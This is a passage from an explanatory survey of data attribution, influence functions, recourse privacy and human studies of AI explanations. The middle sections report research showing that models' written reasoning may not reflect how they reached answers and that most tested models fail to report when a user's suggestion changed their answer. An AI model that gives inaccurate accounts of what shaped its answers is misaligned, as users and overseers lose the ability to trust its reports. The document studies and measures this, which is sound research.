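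If the invented bank's estimate were off by the same proportion, five deletions would lower the score by 0.075 instead of 0.06. An applicant who had reached 53,000 would then be refused. A $\delta$ of 0.015 would prevent this and raise the advised figure to 53,750, but the experiments used no such margin. The error is usually much smaller in a large dataset, except for clusters of very unusual people.

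Hu and colleagues also studied a partial remedy that removes the most influential example, refits the model, recomputes all the influences and repeats. In their tests on concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, this found sets with more influence than a single ranking did, but it needs far more computing and cannot undo a bad first choice.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an exact method for some linear models. When the quantity of interest is a single regression coefficient, the effect of deleting a set is a fraction whose numerator is determined by the deleted examples and whose denominator is determined by the remaining ones. The algorithm starts with an estimate of the fraction's largest possible value. In each round, it uses the estimate to score every example, selects the $k$ highest-scoring ones and updates the estimate, stopping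 when the set no longer changes. Each round takes time proportional to $n$. The method does not cover the logistic regressions in the ROCERF experiments, because their retrained parameters have no such simple formula.

### Advice that reveals less about the training data

Recourse can also undermine the privacy of people whose data stays in the model. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that the size of the recommended change can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. Training tends to push the line between approval and refusal away from the training examples, so people in the training data often need a larger change. An attacker needs only one recommendation for a person. The attack works best when the model has memorised its training data and the data has many features.

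Huang and colleagues tried two defences based on differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single person's record can change the probability of any output by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. In most of their tests, both defences reduced the attacks to about the level of guessing.

The first defence trains the whole model privately. On home-equity loans, this lowered test accuracy from 85% to 53% with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and 56% with $\varepsilon$ at 1, barely better than random guessing. This is discouraging for Pawelczyk and colleagues' conjecture that private training would also help recourse survive deletions.

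The other defence leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to the applicant's predicted probability before computing the advice. Huang and colleagues preferred it because the model stays accurate. But the noise is as likely to raise the probability as to lower it, so about half of the applicants would seem closer to approval than they are and would be advised to change too little. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, an applicant whose true probability is 40% has a 45% chance of a noisy probability above 50%, and the formula would then recommend a change in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues compared the overall distribution of distances with and without noise, which cannot reveal this problem.

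*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes cases in which deleting one person's data compromises the privacy of others who never asked for deletion.

### Influence as an explanation

ROCERF uses influences to protect an explanation, but they can also serve as one. In the ROCERF formula, $\beta(x)$ is the gradient of an applicant's score. Replacing it with the gradient of the model's error on a test example, and changing the sign, gives the standard influence score of a training example $z_j$ for a test example $z$:

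$$\tau(z_j, z) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_j)$$

Data attribution, now Ma's main subject, could produce a list of the past borrowers whose records contributed most to a loan applicant's rejection. The list might expose a biased or mislabelled record, but it would not show the applicant what to change, and sharing it with them could reveal other people's data.

The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues divides the methods into four families: influence functions, methods that average an example's contribution over many training sets, methods that follow the training process, and methods that simulate the effect of different training data. In the 2025 conference talk *Data Attribution*, Ma lists three uses: explaining a prediction through training examples, detecting unsafe training data, and paying copyright holders.

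These uses require trustworthy scores, but researchers don't yet have a good way to check them. Hu and colleagues criticise a popular test, the Linear Datamodeling Score, because it assumes that the influence of a group of training examples is the sum of their individual influences. A method that makes the same mistaken assumption could therefore score well.

If people are paid based on influence scores, they have a reason to manipulate them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), another paper from Ma's group, describes a hypothetical developer who pays for the 100 training examples that most influence each test prediction. A dishonest contributor slightly alters real images, keeping the correct labels, until the developer's current model becomes unsure of them. Unusual examples have large gradients, so they tend to get high influence scores. The attacker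 only needs to be able to query the model.

In one test on handwritten digits, an attacker who supplied 100 of 11,000 training images raised their share of the payments from 0.98% to 6.31%. Across five settings, the attack raised the share to between 185% and 644% of its original value, including 263% for a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the digits. On colour photographs, where the attack was weakest, random changes raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, while the attack raised it to 1.76%. Wang and colleagues tested only payments. However, a company that used the same scores to decide whose data caused a harmful output would face a similar problem, because contributors would have a reason to make their data look less influential.

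## Checking whether an explanation matches the model and helps its user

An attribution score that nobody has manipulated can still mislead people. It may not match what the model did, and even if it does, it may not help anyone make a better decision. Ma has worked on both problems, in the 2023 chain-of-thought study and in OpenHEXAI.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and the words of a question

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Wu and colleagues looked at gradients instead. They expected an answer to depend more on the important words of a question if the model wrote out its reasoning first.

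The researchers used four sets of 50 questions: film reviews to label, coin-flip puzzles, GSM8K mathematics problems and CommonsenseQA questions. Each prompt had eight solved examples, either with or without reasoning steps. They marked the words a person would need to answer each question, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. Then they scored every token before the answer by its influence on the answer, using gradient × input and the size of the gradient, each in an ordinary and a contrastive version.

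The researchers mainly tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Contrary to their expectation, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of the marked words on all four sets and with all four methods. But the scores also changed much less when the researchers reworded the coin and mathematics questions, and varied less when GPT-J answered the same question 20 times with some randomness.

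Some of that steadiness may arise only because the scores are smaller. Wu and colleagues compared the absolute sizes of the changes, so smaller scores would look steadier even if rewording changed them by the same proportion. A change of one fifth, for example, is 2 for a score of 10 but 0.2 for a score of 1. The pattern also did not appear on the coin puzzles for GPT-Neo, one of the two smaller models.

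Although the scores became steadier, GPT-J's answers to the original mathematics problems hardly improved. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the number correct from one to two, compared with 25 to 32 on the film reviews. The study's main illustration of steadiness therefore comes from problems that GPT-J almost always got wrong. Wu and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger models, where chain-of-thought prompting helps more. They also marked the relevant words themselves, with no firm rules for the reviews and the quiz. The attribution methods gave significantly different values.

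Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the influence was spread over a longer text. Another possible reason is that the gradient measures only a word's direct effect on the answer, with the written reasoning held fixed. For example, GPT-J might write "the coin was flipped once, which is an odd number" and then answer "no". If the answer depends mostly on that sentence, and the sentence depends on the question, the word "flips" in the question would get a low score even though it determined the answer.

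### What a score means for generated text

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) calls a closely related mistake the self-attribution fallacy. A model that translates "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est" and then "noir". The three French words help predict "noir", so they get high scores. Someone who concludes that the English sentence hardly mattered has misread the scores, because the model wrote "noir" to translate "black".

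Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients, which moves from an empty input to the real one in small steps, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the input. In the earlier example of a model that caps its total at 1, "superb" and "wonderful" each had a value of 1.5, and gradient × input gave both words 0. Integrated Gradients gives each word 0.5, because the total reaches the cap a third of the way along and the average gradient is therefore 1/3.

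When a small open model answered 120 short factual questions, 29% of the attribution went to words the model had already written and 25% to the question. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. Nguyen then held the written words fixed, so that only the prompt could receive scores. On average, only 56% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same. The ranking also changed when Nguyen explained the probability of the same word instead of its logarithm. The scores were still informative, since deleting tokens in order of their scores usually hurt the prediction more than deleting them at random.

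To trace the indirect influence that a gradient misses, a method must measure how the question affects the reasoning as well as how the reasoning affects the answer. AttriCoT, presented by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), splits the question and the model's output into units, such as sentences or reasoning steps. It deletes one unit at a time, recalculates how likely the model would be to write each later unit, and fits a linear formula to the results. A question of 10 units with an output of 40 units takes about 50 runs.

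The researchers tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. They deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much less likely the later text became. They report an improvement of up to 15–30% on GSM8K over Thought Anchors, the closest earlier method, but their scores give an improvement of 3–19% over the better of the two versions of Thought Anchors they ran. The test also favours AttriCoT somewhat, because the method and the test both delete text and measure the same probability.

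Wei and colleagues also found that the question's influence was high at the start of the output, dropped, and rose again past the middle. They think the models were checking their answers against the question, but have not confirmed this. AttriCoT can show which written steps affect later ones, but not reasoning the model never wrote down.

### Training models to report what they used

A more direct check would be to ask the model to rank the steps itself. When Wei and colleagues tried this, the models' rankings scored only 40–54% as high as AttriCoT's.

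Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can report when a user's suggestion changed their answer. A suggestion counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it, but at most once in four tries without it. It counts as having made no difference if the model gives that answer in at least three of four tries without it. The score is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model reported as influencing its answer and the share of the others that it did not. A model that always reports an influence, or never does, scores 0.50.

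Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions, but also 23% of those that had made no difference. Its score of 0.66 is the average of that 55% and the 77% of the latter that it did not credit.

The researchers' CREDIT training method reruns the model without the suggestion, corrects the last line of its original response to state whether the suggestion mattered, and trains the model on the corrected response. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to admit the influence in its reasoning gave a score of 0.74 for the reasoning but left the final answer at 0.50, so a user who reads only the answer would not learn whether the suggestion mattered.

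CREDIT is least accurate when the model's answer agrees with the user's suggestion, which is when users need it most, because they can't tell whether the model would have given that answer anyway. Qwen3-8B scored 0.77 in these cases. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its score for reports about tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, and even the full training raised its score for reports about notes in the system prompt only from 0.62 to 0.63.

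In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict how the original's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Training raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 8.9% to 83.4%. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same task, reached 58.1%. This suggests that a model's own internals help it learn to describe itself, though it still needs training to do so.

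Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to make the predictions. They gave it a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the passage. They then added an explanation of the first answer and counted how many more predictions were exactly right.

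| Explanation | Change in correct predictions, in points (three models) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's chain of thought, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single words, the kind of explanation AMPLIFY uses, barely helped. Chains of thought helped most, but much of their value came from the information they contained about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but also improved predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. It is also unclear whether people would benefit in the same way as GPT-5-mini.

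### How an OpenHEXAI study works

OpenHEXAI is for studies in which a person makes a decision with an AI's help. A study has these steps:

1. The researcher chooses one of seven datasets, a logistic regression or a neural network already trained on it, and one of six attribution methods.
2. The software picks test cases at random and computes the model's predictions and attribution scores.
3. Participants give consent, read the instructions and answer attention-check questions. Anyone who fails is out.
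4. Each participant makes 20 decisions. The screen shows a table of facts about a person, the AI's prediction and a bar chart of the features, with the most influential at the top.
5. Participants fill in an exit survey, rating statements such as "I trust the system's predictions" from 1 to 5.
6. The researcher completes an evaluation card, a checklist that records details such as the budget, the participants' pay and who was left out of the analysis.

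The software then calculates accuracy, speed, fairness and the rates of two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is the share of all decisions in which the person accepts a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is the share in which the person rejects a correct one. When there are only two possible answers, every mistake is one of these two kinds, so the two shares add up to the error rate.

### The benchmark with 371 participants

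Ma and colleagues ran their own benchmark with 371 people from the recruitment site Prolific, none chosen for expertise. About half judged borrowers from German Credit. The others predicted which former prisoners in a North Carolina dataset, RCDV, would reoffend. Each group of about 30 saw either the facts alone, the facts and the AI's prediction, or both with an explanation from one of four methods. One method, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input.

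| What participants saw | German Credit accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Trust (1–5) | RCDV accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.497 | 0.192 | 0.312 | – | 0.533 |
| Facts and prediction | 0.624 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 3.27 | 0.545 |
| With LIME | 0.602 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 3.57 | 0.580 |
| With SHAP | 0.758 | 0.198 | 0.044 | 3.42 | 0.570 |
| With SmoothGrad | 0.552 | 0.290 | 0.158 | 3.53 | 0.528 |
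| With Integrated Gradients | 0.737 | 0.168 | 0.095 | 2.90 | 0.568 |
| AI alone | 0.675 | – | – | – | 0.595 |

(The over-reliance, under-reliance and trust figures are for German Credit.)

On German Credit, only the SHAP and Integrated Gradients groups beat the AI. The SHAP group accepted wrong predictions in 19.8% of decisions and rejected correct ones in 4.4%, for a total error rate of 24.2%. LIME and SmoothGrad left people less accurate than the prediction alone. On RCDV, all six groups scored between 0.528 and 0.580, below the AI's 0.595.

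The over-reliance score can count mistakes that people made without relying on the AI. People who saw only the facts scored 0.192, although they never saw a prediction, because they made some of the same mistakes as the AI. The score also can't exceed the AI's error rate, so a more accurate AI tends to lower it whatever people do. Dividing the score by the AI's error rate is more informative. If the AI was wrong in 32.5% of the cases each group saw, the SHAP group accepted about 61% of its mistakes and the SmoothGrad group about 89%.

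Participants did not trust the AI more when its explanations helped them more. Their trust was lowest with Integrated Gradients (2.90), which raised their accuracy a lot, and was 3.53 with SmoothGrad, which lowered their accuracy. With 30 people in each group, this gap is only about twice its standard error, so it may not reappear in another study. It is still a good reason to measure people's decisions instead of relying on a trust survey.

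There is also reason to doubt the SHAP result. The SHAP group spent an average of only 3.7 seconds on each borrower, the least of any German Credit group and very little time to read a table and a bar chart.

The AI may have been a poor test case. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on one of the two labels, was 0.806. Because 67.5% of borrowers were good risks, a model that called every borrower a good risk would also score 2 × 0.675 ÷ (2 × 0.675 + 0.325) = 0.806. The AI therefore seems never to have correctly identified a bad risk. It may have given everyone the same label, although the paper's fairness scores show a difference between men and women that such a model could not produce. If it did label everyone the same, a participant could have matched it by agreeing 20 times in a row, and the explanations were for a model that hardly distinguished between borrowers.

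The paper's text contradicts its tables in two places. Ma and colleagues write that SHAP had the lowest over-reliance on German Credit and the highest on RCDV, but in the tables Integrated Gradients had the lowest on German Credit (0.168) and SmoothGrad had the highest on RCDV (0.336). They also write that LIME reduced unfairness on both datasets compared with predictions alone, but on German Credit both measures of unfairness rose, from 0.118 to 0.174 and from 0.171 to 0.175.

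They also used the results in a power analysis to estimate how many participants a future study would need for an 80% chance of detecting differences as large as those observed, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there are none. The estimate was 154 people for German Credit, where 186 had taken part, and 22,395 for RCDV, where 185 had. The whole benchmark had a budget of $2,000, so at the same cost per person, an RCDV study would need about $120,000. The RCDV estimate is so large mainly because the groups' scores were so close, and a difference that small would rarely matter in practice.

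### Other studies of people using explanations

Later research gives little support for large gains like SHAP's. A meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with no help, but little better than with the predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, which suggests that the gap between SHAP and SmoothGrad on German Credit may be specific to that experiment.

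Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose significantly after the explanation. The study was small, with about 27 people judging by its test statistics. Because the explanation always came last, some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the question a third time.

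A much larger experiment had a better result, with explanations improving people's performance. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, randomly assigned 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with AI predictions, or with AI predictions and explanations.

Researchers often score explanations with a formula to avoid the cost of such studies. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared standard scores for Shapley-value explanations, the family that includes SHAP, with 3,735 cases of people working with an AI. The scores poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation and how confident they felt in their decisions.
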